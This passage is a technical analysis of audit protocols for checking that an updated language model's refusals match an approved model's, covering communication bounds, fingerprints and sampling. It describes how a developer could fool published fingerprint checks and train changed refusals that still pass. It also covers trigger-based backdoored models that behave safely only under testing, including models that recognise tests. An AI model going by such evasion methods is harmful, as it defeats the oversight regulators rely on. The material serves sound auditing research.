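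A larger problem for an audit is that these figures depend on which prompts are on the agreed list. The stored data affect only the model's predictions on the sequences it memorised, so if the list leaves those out, two models with different data in memory may behave identically on it. With one-bit outputs, a list would need at least 3.6 trillion prompts for log₂ K to reach 450 GB.

For the million refusals, the length of the list sets the limit, because a large model has far more capacity than it needs. At 0.78 bits per parameter, about 1.3 million parameters would be enough to memorise a million random labels, and current language models have billions. Kajitsuka and Sato also prove that an idealised transformer needs about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to be able to memorise any labelling of N inputs. For a million prompts, that is on the order of 1,000 parameters. Since there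 are 2^1,000,000 possible labellings, each of those parameters must hold about 1,000 bits. With 16-bit parameters, at least 62,500 are necessary. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a developer could train a large model to show any pattern of refusals on the list, and to set log₂ K at 1,000,000.

### What both sides already know

K can be much smaller if both sides know how the models were made. Suppose the regulator approved a public base model with an adapter (a small set of added weights), and the update uses the same base model with a different adapter. Both sides have the base model, so they only need to compare the adapters' effects.

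LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, leaves each weight matrix of the base model fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank 16, where each thin matrix is 16 numbers wide, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 131,072 new parameters, compared with the 16.8 million it already has. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, put the adapter's total at about 40 million parameters for a model with 7 billion. At 16 bits each, that is 640 million bits, so the developer never has to send more than 80 MB, compared with 14 GB for the weights of the whole model.

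Tan and colleagues also give an estimate from below. They trained adapters on random token sequences, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole models, and found that LoRA adapters on a small base model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the 40-million-parameter adapter could hold about 10 MB. The amount stored per parameter also depends on where the adapter is placed in the model. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the layers that process each token separately and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

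*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 added parameters, 26 bytes in all, got a model with 8 billion parameters to score 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the approved model and the update differed from a shared base only in those 13 parameters, 208 bits would be enough to compare them. A small K therefore doesn't mean that the update has changed little.

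This knowledge reduces K only if it is certain. Suppose a public program predicts each refusal correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The developer could then send a compressed list of exceptions, using about 81,000 bits on average. But a model that differed from most of the predictions would still be possible, so K wouldn't change, and the worst case would still take a million bits. An auditor who takes the developer's word that the update is an adapter is assuming the developer is honest.

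### Tolerating some differences

The disclosure argument's first premise, that agreement means equality, is stricter than most regulators would want. A more lenient auditor might accept identical behaviours, reject any two that differ on a fraction ε or more of the N prompts, and give either verdict in between. An auditor who can accept a small risk of error could meet this standard while seeing far less, by checking a random sample of prompts, but the third premise still requires certainty.

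The fooling set comes from an error-correcting code, a collection of strings (codewords) in which any two differ in at least εN positions. When both models' behaviour is the same codeword, the auditor must accept. Swapping one model between two such pairs with different codewords makes the behaviours in each pair differ on at least εN prompts, so the auditor must reject. With M codewords, the auditor therefore needs at least log₂ M bits.

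A greedy procedure shows how large M can be. It picks any string, deletes every string that differs from it in fewer than εN positions, and repeats with the remaining strings until none are left. For ε up to one half, each step deletes at most 2^(H(ε)N) strings, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy. There are 2^N strings at the start, so the procedure picks at least 2^((1−H(ε))N) codewords, and the audit takes at least (1 − H(ε))N bits. For the million prompts, that is about 919,000 bits at a tolerance of 1% and 500,000 at 11%.

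The number of bits actually required is higher, and Kozachinskiy (2015) determines it almost exactly in *Some Bounds on Communication Complexity of Gap Hamming Distance*. Let t be the number of differences at which the auditor must reject. Consider all strings x for which the matching pair (x, x) produces one particular transcript. Any two such strings x and y must differ in fewer than t positions, because otherwise the auditor would wrongly accept the pair (x, y). By a known theorem, the largest such set is about the size of a ball, meaning all strings within t/2 differences of some centre. The number of transcripts is therefore at least 2^N divided by the size of that ball, which gives about (1 − H(ε/2))N bits.

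Kozachinskiy's matching protocol works with three prompts and an auditor who is required to reject only when all three decisions differ. Every three-bit string differs from either 000 or 111 in at most one bit. The developer sends one bit, instead of all three, to indicate which is closer to the new model's string. The auditor accepts if the reference model's string also differs from that one in at most one bit. For example, if the new model's string is 010, the developer indicates 000. A reference string of 010 passes, while 101 differs from 000 in two bits and fails. For longer lists of prompts, the developer identifies the nearest string in a larger set of centres.

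For the million prompts, the near-exact communication requirement is about 955,000 bits at 1% and 693,000 at 11%. Allowing the auditor to miss almost 10,000 changed decisions therefore saves less than 5% of the communication. At 50%, no fooling set gives a bound above 21 bits, because the Plotkin bound, a classical limit on codes, allows at most 2,000,000 strings of length one million that all differ from one another on at least half their positions. Kozachinskiy's formula gives about 189,000 bits at 50%.

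Even these savings are possible only if either verdict is acceptable in borderline cases. Suppose instead that the auditor must be certain, accepting up to a changed decisions and rejecting a + 1 or more. A reduction to equality shows that this takes at least N − a bits, because if the two models always disagree on the last a prompts, they pass only when they agree on all the others. *Lower bounds on the Deterministic and Quantum Communication Complexity of Hamming-Distance Problems* uses the rank method to raise this bound to N − 2 bits for every a below N, and to N bits when a is at most a quarter of the square root of N. With a million prompts, a sharp limit of 250 changes therefore takes at least 1,000,000 bits, and a sharp limit of 10,000 takes at least 999,998.

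### Small classes of models

Sometimes only a small part of a system decides whether to refuse. Suppose the approved model and the update share a frozen network that turns each prompt into 4,096 numbers, but each has its own linear classifier, which decides by comparing a weighted sum of those numbers with a threshold. Each classifier is a single threshold neuron again, and a bound that Baldi and Vershynin use limits it to about 38,400 bits on a million prompts, however precise the weights are. Storing its 4,097 parameters at 16 bits each would take 65,552 bits.

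Bounds like this depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, define it as the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. For the linear classifier, it is 4,097. If the list contains a set of that size with this property, checking exact agreement takes at least 4,097 bits.

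When the auditor tolerates differences, the codewords must all be behaviours that the class can produce. The packing number is the largest number of such behaviours that pairwise differ on at least a fraction ε of the prompts, and the fooling-set bound is its logarithm. *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) gives a form of Haussler's lemma in which a class of VC dimension d contains a set of at most (4e²/δ)^d behaviours, with e ≈ 2.718, such that every behaviour in the class differs from some member of the set on at most a fraction δ of the prompts. The same expression with δ = ε limits the packing number.

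The length of the list doesn't appear in this formula, and a simpler proof of a slightly weaker bound shows why. Take a collection of behaviours, any two of which differ on more than a fraction δ of the prompts. A random sample of m prompts, where m depends on δ and the logarithm of the collection's size, has a good chance of distinguishing every pair. Each behaviour then has a different pattern on the sample. A class of VC dimension d can show at most (em/d)^d patterns on m prompts, so the collection can't contain more behaviours than that. Since m grows only logarithmically with the collection's size, this limits how large the collection can be, whatever the length of the list.

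For the linear classifier with a tolerance of 1%, Haussler's lemma caps the fooling-set bound at about 47,000 bits. It also gives a protocol that uses a set of behaviours with a member within 0.5% of every possible behaviour. The developer sends the member nearest to the model's behaviour, which takes about 51,000 bits, and the auditor accepts if the reference is also within 0.5% of that member. On a million prompts, this saves no bits, because exact comparison takes at most 38,400. On a billion prompts, the limit for exact comparison rises to about 79,000 bits, or 65,552 if the developer sends the 16-bit weights, while the tolerant protocol still takes about 51,000.

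Haussler's lemma gives no such saving for a whole language model. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. They assume weights of unlimited precision. With 16-bit weights, the network has at most 2^(16W) settings, and producing every pattern on d inputs takes 2^d of them, so the VC dimension can't exceed 16W. For models with billions of weights, even 16W is far above a million, so every pattern of refusals on the million prompts may be possible. If so, reaching a verdict on them with certainty still takes about 955,000 bits at a tolerance of 1%.

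## Short random fingerprints and when they can be trusted

The third premise of the disclosure argument requires a verdict that is never wrong, but few auditors need that certainty. An auditor who accepts an error rate of one in a trillion can compare the million decisions using 122 bits. The method compares fingerprints, which are short values computed from each model's string of decisions at a random point. If the strings differ, their fingerprints almost certainly differ.

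### A polynomial fingerprint

The method treats the string as the coefficients of a polynomial and does arithmetic modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. For a string x₁x₂…xₙ and a point r between 0 and p − 1, the fingerprint is

x₁ + x₂r + x₃r² + … + xₙrⁿ⁻¹ (mod p).

The developer picks a point r at random, computes this value for the new model's string, and sends r and the value to the auditor. The auditor computes the value for the reference's string at r and accepts if the two values agree. Equal strings always pass, so a rejection proves that the strings differ, but an acceptance can be wrong because different strings can have the same value at r.

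With three prompts and p = 11, suppose the new model's string is 011 and the approved model's is 110. Their polynomials are r + r² and 1 + r. At r = 4 the values modulo 11 are 9 and 5, so the auditor rejects. At r = 10 both values are 0, so the auditor wrongly accepts. The difference between the polynomials is r² − 1, which is zero modulo 11 only at r = 1 and r = 10, so two of the eleven points give the wrong verdict.

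For strings of length n, the difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1, which has at most n − 1 roots modulo a prime p. The chance of a wrong acceptance is therefore at most (n − 1)/p, whichever two strings the parties hold. *High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings* (2015) proves the same bound for strings over larger alphabets.

For the million prompts, let p be 2⁶¹ − 1, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The point and the value take 61 bits each, or 122 in total, and the error is at most one in 2.3 trillion. This p is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of two, so a computer can find remainders with shifts instead of slow divisions. *The Power of Simple Tabulation Hashing* (2010) credits this trick to Carter and Wegman. Packing 60 decisions into each coefficient shortens the polynomial to 16,667 terms and lowers the error bound to one in 138 trillion, without adding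 any bits.

The error bound applies to the full value, and truncating it can be risky. According to *Fast Evaluation of Polynomials with Rational Preprocessing* (2026), keeping only the last 32 bits of a value modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 makes some pairs of strings collide at about one point in 540 million, eight times the rate expected from 32 random bits. In the same paper's tests, two popular hash functions built for speed, wyhash and XXH3, gave one pair of inputs the same output for about one random seed in 67 million, while the Mersenne polynomial had no collisions in about a billion seeds.

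### Shared and private random bits

Half of the 122 bits tell the auditor which point the developer chose. The developer could leave them out if both sides saw the same random bits, say from a public lottery held after both models were final. Jacobs, Jeang and colleagues describe the standard protocol for this case in *Communication Complexity of Equality and Error Correcting Codes*. It compares parities on random subsets of the prompts, as Braverman's protocol does, but stops after a fixed number of subsets. Each parity misses a difference half the time, so with 40 subsets the developer sends 40 bits and the chance of missing a difference is about one in 1.1 trillion, however many prompts there are.

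Without shared random bits, the number of bits sent grows with the logarithm of n, because the point has to come from a range that grows with the length of the strings. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that, by Newman's theorem, shared random bits never save more than about log n bits of communication over private ones, and that equality is a problem where they save that much. Jacobs and colleagues give a more exact figure of about log₂(n/ε²) bits for an error of ε. For a million prompts and an error of one in a trillion, that is about 100 bits, so the 122-bit fingerprint is close to the shortest possible.

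Two custodians who each report once to a referee are worse off if their random bits are private, because they can't agree on a point at which to compute values that the referee could compare. *Sketching in Adversarial Environments* (Mironov, Naor and Segev, 2008) describes a way round this. Each custodian encodes its string with the same error-correcting code, so that any difference between the strings spreads over a fixed fraction of the codeword. Each then writes its codeword as a square table. One sends a random row and the other a random column, and the referee compares the two bits where the row and column cross.

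The greedy procedure gives a code in which any two 4,000,000-bit codewords differ in at least 21% of their positions. Each codeword fills a 2,000 by 2,000 table, so each custodian sends 2,000 bits plus 11 to identify the row or column. One round detects a mismatch at least 21% of the time. Getting the chance of missing a mismatch below one in a trillion takes 118 independent rounds, or about 237,000 bits from each custodian.

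| Random bits | Arrangement | Growth with n | For 1,000,000 prompts, error below one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Developer sends to auditor | n | 1,000,000 bits (no error) |
| Shared | Developer sends to auditor | constant | 40 bits |
| Private | Developer sends to auditor | log n | 122 bits |
| Private | Two custodians and a referee | √n | 237,000 bits from each |
| Shared | Two custodians and a referee | constant | 40 bits from each |

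No private-coin scheme for the referee can make both reports grow more slowly than √n. Mironov and colleagues cite a theorem by Babai and Kimmel that the product of the two reports' lengths must be at least proportional to n. One report can therefore be shorter if the other is longer. With a table of 20,000 rows and 200 columns, the new model's custodian would send rows of 200 bits and the regulator's custodian would send columns of 20,000 bits, which cuts the developer's disclosure by a factor of almost ten.

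### Why the n-bit theorem still holds

None of these protocols contradicts the fooling-set proof. Once r is fixed, the fingerprint protocol is deterministic and has far fewer than 2ⁿ transcripts, so it must give a wrong verdict on some pairs. But those pairs change with r, and the protocol is wrong on any given pair for at most n − 1 of the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible values of r.

An auditor who wanted certainty could ask for more points. Two different polynomials with 16,667 terms can agree at no more than 16,666 points, so matching values at 16,667 points would prove that the strings are equal. If both sides choose the points beforehand, the developer only has to send the values. At 61 bits each, the values take 1,016,687 bits in total, slightly more than the string itself.

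Jacobs and colleagues prove that testing equality takes more communication when the two sides share few random bits. With m shared random bits and an allowed error of ε, it takes at least on the order of n/(ε2ᵐ) bits of communication, up to a maximum of n. For the million prompts, with 20 random bits and an error of one in 10,000, that is about 9,500 bits. If ε is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, failing on even one outcome of the random bits would exceed the allowed error, and the requirement returns to n bits.

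They also show that equality requires the least communication of all problems with a fooling set of a given size, once the parties may use shared random bits. A large fooling set therefore guarantees very little about how many bits a randomized audit needs. The one-sided standard has an equally large fooling set, but checking it still takes a number of bits proportional to n, by Braverman's bound for disjointness.

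Fingerprints also reveal less to outsiders than error-free protocols do. A competitor who records a 61-bit value learns at most 61 bits about the million decisions, but can use the value to test guesses. If the new model were one of 1,024 archived versions, a competitor with copies of them all could compute each version's value at r and almost certainly identify which one it was.

### When the developer knows the random point

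The error bound holds for any two strings chosen independently of r. Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, describe the usual guarantee as a game in which the adversary must name both inputs before the hash function is drawn. If a regulator instead publishes its random choices along with the audit rules, the developer can design a new model to pass, even if an honest inspector computes the model's fingerprint.

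The 40 parities are the easiest to defeat. Changing the decisions on a group of prompts leaves all 40 parities the same if each parity's subset contains an even number of those prompts. Any 41 prompts include such a group, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds it almost instantly. The developer can choose the 41 prompts where it would most like the model to behave differently. Boyle and colleagues point out that the same attack breaks a published linear hash for measuring how far apart two strings are.

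The polynomial fingerprint takes more work to break. Among roughly √p randomly chosen strings, two are likely to share a value, and for the 61-bit prime √p is about 1.5 billion. *On the mathematics behind rolling hashes and anti-hash tests* (dacin21, 2018) uses this birthday effect to break programming-contest entries that fix r in advance and use a 32-bit prime. Another method, lattice reduction, searches for small whole numbers that satisfy an equation modulo p. *X-MAS CTF 2019* (pwnthem0le, 2019), a write-up of a hacking competition, uses it to construct a text that collides under a known polynomial hash.

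To pass the audit, the update must match the approved model's fingerprint, which is a little harder than finding any two strings that collide. The developer can choose 64 prompts and split them into two groups of 32. Each group allows about 4.3 billion combinations of changed decisions, and the developer looks for one combination from each group whose effects on the fingerprint cancel out. There are 2⁶⁴ such pairs to consider and about 2⁶¹ possible fingerprints, so about eight pairs should leave the fingerprint unchanged. One group's effects fit in 34 gigabytes of memory. A large model can probably learn any pattern of refusals on the list, so the developer could then train the update to make those changes.

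The developer may learn the random bits early even if no one is careless. Hadad and Naor (2025), in *Shared Randomness in Locally Checkable Problems*, note that shared randomness needs a trusted source, and that even a trusted source may have to supply it before the inputs are final. If the regulator reuses one r for a series of updates, the developer also knows it from the second audit onwards. The auditor should therefore draw a fresh r for each audit, after the developer has fixed its model, perhaps by publishing a commitment to it. The developer shouldn't draw r itself, because it could pick a point where the two polynomials agree.

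Mironov and colleagues asked what honest parties can still do when the adversary sees all public random bits before choosing the inputs. In their setting, two parties each receive a set as a long series of insertions and deletions and can store only a short summary, called a sketch. They can't communicate until the series ends. One of their examples is plagiarism detection, where the suspected plagiarist writes one of the documents being compared. In an audit, the sets could be the prompts that each model refuses.

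For sets of at most K elements, sketches provably need about √K bits, up to logarithmic factors, and there is a protocol that achieves this. For 10,000 refusals, √K is 100. The protocol works against an adversary with unlimited computing power because each party also tosses private coins and uses them to store a random sample of an encoded version of its set. The encoding must change only slightly when an element is added but differ greatly between any two sets. The protocol therefore encodes each set as several codewords, so that for any two sets at least one codeword differs in most places. The lower bound comes from the referee problem, because if shorter sketches worked, two parties could send them to a referee and beat the lower bound for that problem.

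### Collision-resistant hashing

An adversary who knows the random bits is less dangerous if their computing power is limited. A collision-resistant hash function compresses long strings into short outputs. Different strings can share an output, but no efficient algorithm can find such a pair. In the formal definition, the function is drawn at random from a family, and the adversary can study it before searching. With a 256-bit output, a birthday search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, compared with 2³⁰·⁵ for the 61-bit prime.

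*Low Communication Complexity Protocols, Collision Resistant Hash Functions and Secret Key-Agreement Protocols* (Cohen and Naor, 2022) studies this situation under the name "preset public coins". An efficient adversary reads a public random string and then chooses both inputs. The parties then run their protocol, and may also toss private coins. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, the parties can hash their n-bit strings down to λ bits and run the private-coin protocols on the hashes. Communication falls from √n to √λ with a referee, and from log n to log λ when the parties talk directly. For a million prompts and 256-bit hashes, √n is 1,000 and √λ is 16. These figures are for a constant chance of error, such as one in three. An auditor who wants a negligible chance of error can ask for all 256 bits of the hash.

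Cohen and Naor also prove a near-converse. Any protocol that communicates less than √n bits with a referee, or less than a small multiple of log n bits in a conversation, can be used to build a distributional collision-resistant hash function. This is weaker than an ordinary collision-resistant hash function because an adversary may be able to find some collisions, but it can't produce them with nearly the same probabilities as a perfectly random choice of colliding pair.

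For the referee case, the proof turns the protocol into a hash function. If each custodian's report has at most c bits, the proof fixes about 277(c + 1) random outcomes of the first custodian's private coins and hashes a string x to the list of reports that custodian would send on x under those outcomes. For almost every x, this list is enough to estimate the referee's probability of accepting to within 0.1, whatever the other custodian sends. If x and x′ have the same list, the referee can barely tell them apart, so when the other custodian holds x, the chances of a wrong verdict on x and on x′ add up to at least 0.8. Anyone who could find random collisions in the hash could therefore find inputs that break the protocol.

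The list has about 277c(c + 1) bits, where c is the length of a report in bits, and it counts as a hash only if it is shorter than the string. With these constants and a million prompts, reports can be at most 59 bits long. Full collision resistance is enough to build short protocols. Distributional collision resistance, which is weaker, is necessary, but Cohen and Naor leave open whether it is also enough.

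The last result on preset coins needs no unproven assumption. A constant-length protocol can work for strings of any length when the shared random bits are drawn after the inputs, but never when the bits are preset. A protocol that short allows so few possible lists that an efficient adversary can try random pairs of strings until it finds two with the same list. In the simplest case, the 40-bit fingerprint, there are about a trillion possible values, so a birthday search finds a collision after about a million attempts.

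With secrecy, a constant number of bits can be enough again. Cohen and Naor consider parties who talk freely before the inputs exist, while the adversary listens. If the parties can still agree on a secret key, c bits of communication later give an error of about 2⁻ᶜ. An auditor and an independent inspector could therefore go back to 40-bit fingerprints if they kept the random subsets secret from the developer.

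Hashing is less useful for standards other than equality. Boyle and colleagues prove that no hash shorter than the original strings can reliably reveal whether two sets overlap, which rules out a short hash for the one-sided standard. Such a hash also can't reliably reveal the exact number of changed decisions. For an auditor who tolerates some changes, Boyle and colleagues propose hashing many overlapping subsets of the string separately and counting how many of the hashes agree. The fewer the changes, the more hashes agree. But this works only if there is a wide gap between the acceptable and unacceptable numbers of changes. They show that a gap of √n/2, or 500 prompts in a million, is too narrow for any compressing hash.

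### Fingerprints of weights and of behaviour

A developer can also fingerprint the weight file instead of the outputs, which is much easier because nobody has to run the model. For the trillion-parameter model's file of 16 trillion bits, a polynomial modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 would give an error bound of about one in nine million. The next Mersenne prime, 2⁸⁹ − 1, lowers the bound to less than one in a quadrillion, with a 178-bit message. The polynomial method would require the auditor to have its own copy of the approved file to evaluate at each new r. With a collision-resistant hash, the regulator can store 256 bits at approval and does not need to hold the weights.

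If the fingerprints match, the files are identical, barring a small chance of error or a collision, which is hard to find. Identical files behave identically if the rest of the system is the same and the outputs are repeatable. A mismatch proves that the files differ, but not that the models behave differently.

Rescaling a hidden unit can change a network's weight file without changing its behaviour. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so that an input z contributes 3 × max(0, 2z). Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives 1.5 × max(0, 4z). Both expressions equal 6z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network still computes the same function. Rounding doesn't change this, because in the usual number formats doubling and halving change only the exponent, unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. In a layer of 4,096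 such units, the developer could rescale any subset of them, which gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ weight files with the same behaviour. Almost any two of these files would have different fingerprints.

If a developer instead retrains the model to answer every prompt it used to refuse, the weight fingerprints also fail to match. The auditor can't distinguish this retraining from the harmless rescaling by comparing the two values.

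A weight fingerprint is therefore a good way to check whether a company is running the file that the regulator approved. It can't show whether an update behaves like its predecessor, because any update that changes the weights will fail the comparison, even if its outputs are the same. Comparing behavior requires a fingerprint of the outputs. That fingerprint shortens the message to 122 bits, but someone still has to run the new model on all 1,000,000 prompts to compute it.

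## Certifying agreement from sampled prompts

Running a model on a million prompts usually takes far more resources than sending 122 bits, so an auditor who can query the new model may care more about the number of queries than the length of messages. We assume for now that the answers come from the model the developer actually sells and that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The auditor holds the reference, so each query shows whether the two models agree on one prompt.

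### Certainty takes every prompt

Suppose the auditor has tried 999,999 of the 1,000,000 prompts and every decision matched the reference. The model could still differ on the last prompt, and an auditor who stopped here would wrongly pass it. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers all matched the reference. An audit that must never be wrong therefore takes all 1,000,000 queries when the models match.

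Sending the reference to the developer can cut the disclosure to one bit, but it doesn't reduce the number of times somebody has to run the model.

### How many random prompts are enough

Let ε be the fraction of prompts on which the models disagree. A random prompt misses the disagreement with probability 1 − ε, and m independent random prompts all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Testing ln(1/δ)/ε random prompts is therefore enough to push the chance of a miss below δ. For a 1% disagreement and a 0.1% chance of a miss, this rule gives 691 prompts, and solving 0.99ᵐ = 0.001 directly gives 688. The number of prompts needed doesn't depend on the length of the full prompt list. If the auditor tolerates the same 1% disagreement but must be certain, the audit takes about 955,000 bits of communication.

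The saving disappears when the differences are rare. The table assumes that the auditor never draws the same prompt twice.

| Differing prompts in 1,000,000 | Chance that 688 random prompts catch one | Prompts needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 688 |
| 1,000 | 50% | about 6,900 |
| 100 | 6.7% | about 66,700 |
| 1 | 0.07% | 999,000 |

No method of choosing prompts improves on these figures for every possible model. If the differing prompts are scattered at random, any 688 distinct prompts have the same chance of including one, and the auditor can't use a run of matches to decide where to look next. An auditor who suspects that a developer has loosened its model's refusals on chemistry questions can start there, but then the guarantee depends on the suspicion being right.

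An unchanged model always passes a random-sample test, so a single mismatch proves a difference. The method catches models that differ from the reference on at least 1% of the prompts 99.9% of the time. A clean sample does not establish with 99.9% probability that a model differs on less than 1%, because that probability also depends on how often developers submit changed models.

### Rare triggers

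The fraction ε describes the prompts in the test, and users may send different ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that behave safely except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in testing and common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and owned by someone who lives where it always snows. The auditor wants to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in real use, where each output has a loss between 0 and 1.

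Let m be the number of queries, ε the trigger rate in testing, p the trigger rate in deployment (δ in Srivastava's notation), and L the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. For an auditor who draws test prompts at random, Srivastava proves that the expected error of any estimate is, in the worst case, at least

(pL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If 1 in 10,000 test inputs is a trigger and the auditor makes 1,000 queries, the chance of meeting no trigger is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%. In that case, a safe model and an unsafe one give the same answers. If half of all inputs in deployment are triggers, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the safe model has a risk of 0 and the unsafe one a risk of 0.5. The formula gives an expected error of at least 0.113. The error is in fact at least about twice that, 0.226, because no single estimate can be closer than 0.25 to both risks.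 By the sampling rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger takes about 30,000 queries.

If the auditor can choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, the lower bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε). The proof uses a random polynomial, much like the one behind the fingerprints, to assign every input a number between 0 and 1. Inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Whichever prompt the auditor chooses next, the chance that it is a trigger is still ε, so 1,000 queries find one with probability at most 10%.

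In the worked case, this second bound is only 0.0000225. Triggers scattered by a random polynomial are on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so p drops out of the formula. An auditor who reported zero risk would on average be off by about 0.0001. The result therefore shows that adaptive questioning doesn't help find scattered triggers, but it doesn't show that a dangerous model could pass the audit. The result also requires deployment inputs to be spread over far more possibilities than the auditor can try. If every user sent the same prompt, one query would determine the risk.

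Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap against adaptive auditors. Each input consists of a puzzle and a proposed solution, and the model misbehaves only when the solution is correct. In deployment, whoever prepares the inputs has a secret key that solves the puzzles, so every input is a trigger. An auditor with limited computing power and no key will almost never produce one. The construction fails if the auditor can work backwards from a solution to its puzzle, since it could then build triggers at will. It also requires someone with the key to prepare the inputs in deployment.

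The bounds for both random and adaptive testing assume that the unsafe model answers exactly like the safe one except on triggers, and that the auditor has no prompts from real use. The bounds depend mostly on the second assumption. In the worked case, half of real prompts are triggers, so an auditor who could sample ten prompts from real traffic would see at least one trigger with 99.9% probability. Srivastava says that the models in the proofs are worst cases and that ordinary training may not produce anything like them, though a model that recognises tests would fit the description.

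The paper also has a positive result for auditors who can see inside the model and use a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internals and flags triggers. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it does not flag, minus 1, so a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. To estimate the risk to within r, with failure probability at most η, Srivastava asks for 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) samples from deployment and as many from testing. With r and η both at 5%, an auditor needs about 62,000 of each if the probe is right 90% of the time on each kind of input, and about 990,000 of each if it is right 60% of the time.

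The auditor has to know the probe's two accuracies, because the method uses them to correct for the probe's mistakes. Measuring how many triggers the probe catches requires known triggers, which the auditor couldn't find. The correction is also wrong except in special cases. With a 90% accurate probe, triggers making up 10% of inputs, and a true loss of 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the corrected estimate of the loss on triggers is 0.56 instead of 1. If the auditor can score the model's outputs on deployment samples, it doesn't need a probe, because averaging the losses on about 740 samples gives the same accuracy.

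### Letting the developer do most of the work

An auditor who tolerates some changed decisions has to estimate how often they occur and can't stop at the first mismatch. Let g again be the gap between the highest acceptable rate and the lowest unacceptable one. The random error in a measured rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the number of prompts needed grows like 1/g². Telling a rate of 50% from one of 51%, with a 0.1% chance of error either way, takes about 95,000 random prompts.

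Measured rates near zero vary less from sample to sample, so telling 1% from 2% takes only about 5,500 prompts. Couteau and colleagues note that if the acceptable rate is exactly zero, the number of prompts needed falls to ln(1/δ)/g.

Their protocols need only about 1/g evaluations from the auditor, with an untrusted developer doing the rest. The average they certify can be a refusal rate or the disagreement rate, which is the share of prompts on which the new model's decision differs from the reference's.

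The simplest version works by spot checks:

1. The developer fixes its model and claims a rate. The auditor then picks on the order of 1/g² prompts at random.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns every result.
3. The auditor checks that the average of these results is close to the claim, and reruns the model on about 1/g of the prompts to see whether the returned results are true.

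Suppose the developer claims that its model refuses 40% of the prompts when the real figure is 42%, and the auditor picks 100,000 prompts. The refusal rate in a sample that large will almost certainly be above 41.5%. If the auditor accepts a reported rate of at most 40.5%, the developer has to misreport at least 1% of the results to pass. Rerunning the model on 688 of the prompts, instead of all 100,000, exposes the misreporting with 99.9% probability.

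Unlike the search for a single mismatch, such an audit must sometimes fail an honest developer. Suppose an audit of the claim "the model refuses exactly half the prompts" checked only a few prompts and never failed an honest developer. If the model refused nothing, the auditor would see only answers. The auditor would see the same thing if the model refused exactly half the prompts, all of them outside those few, so the audit would have to pass both models. Couteau and colleagues prove that never failing an honest developer takes a number of evaluations proportional to the length of the list, even when the developer's evaluations count towards the total.

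The developer can run the evaluations for the auditor, but the auditor must itself collect on the order of 1/g² fresh prompts from real users, however many messages the two exchange. To prove this, Couteau and colleagues compare two populations of users, one in which the claim is acceptable and one in which it isn't, with rates 2g apart. A cheating developer facing the second population can invent data from the first and behave exactly as an honest developer would there. The developer's messages therefore don't help the auditor tell the populations apart, and the auditor has to rely on its own sample.

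The proved constants leave a wide range for the number of prompts an auditor needs. For rates between 40% and 60%, a gap of one percentage point and errors of at most 2%, the theorem's lower bound is about 1,100 fresh prompts, while the paper's protocol draws about 424,000.

If the prompts come from a public generator, the developer and the auditor can produce the same prompts from a short random seed, and the auditor needs to generate only the ones it checks. If the seed comes from a lottery drawn after the developer has fixed its model, the developer can evaluate the model once on one public sample, and any number of auditors can check the results.

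The certificate then covers generated prompts and may not carry over to real ones. If the generator's probability for every event is within one percentage point of the real probability, a rate over all generated prompts differs from the real rate by at most one point. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated prompts, the guarantee allows an error of up to 50 points in that group's rate.

Spot checks also assume that the auditor and the developer score replies the same way, but two graders will sometimes disagree about whether a hedged half-answer counts as a refusal. Let κ be the average difference between their scores. An honest developer at the acceptable limit can look worse by κ to the auditor, and a dishonest one at the unacceptable limit can look better by κ, so the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. If g ≤ 2κ, the protocol gives no guarantee.

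In the protocol for this case, the developer states a total for the whole sample, then a total for each half before learning which half the auditor will follow. They keep halving until one prompt is left, and the auditor scores that reply itself. After repeating this many times, the auditor accepts if its scores differ from the developer's no more often than honest graders would disagree. If graders disagree on 2% of replies, a five-point gap shrinks to one point. Up to constant factors, the auditor's evaluations then rise from 20 to 500 and the developer's from 400 to 10,000.

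### Models that can change after the audit

Every guarantee so far holds only if the model stays unchanged after the auditor draws the prompts. Suppose the developer may retrain it afterwards but must keep the audited answers, which the auditor could check again. The 688 matching decisions then guarantee agreement only on those 688 prompts. If the model is flexible enough, the developer can change its decisions on any of the remaining 999,312.

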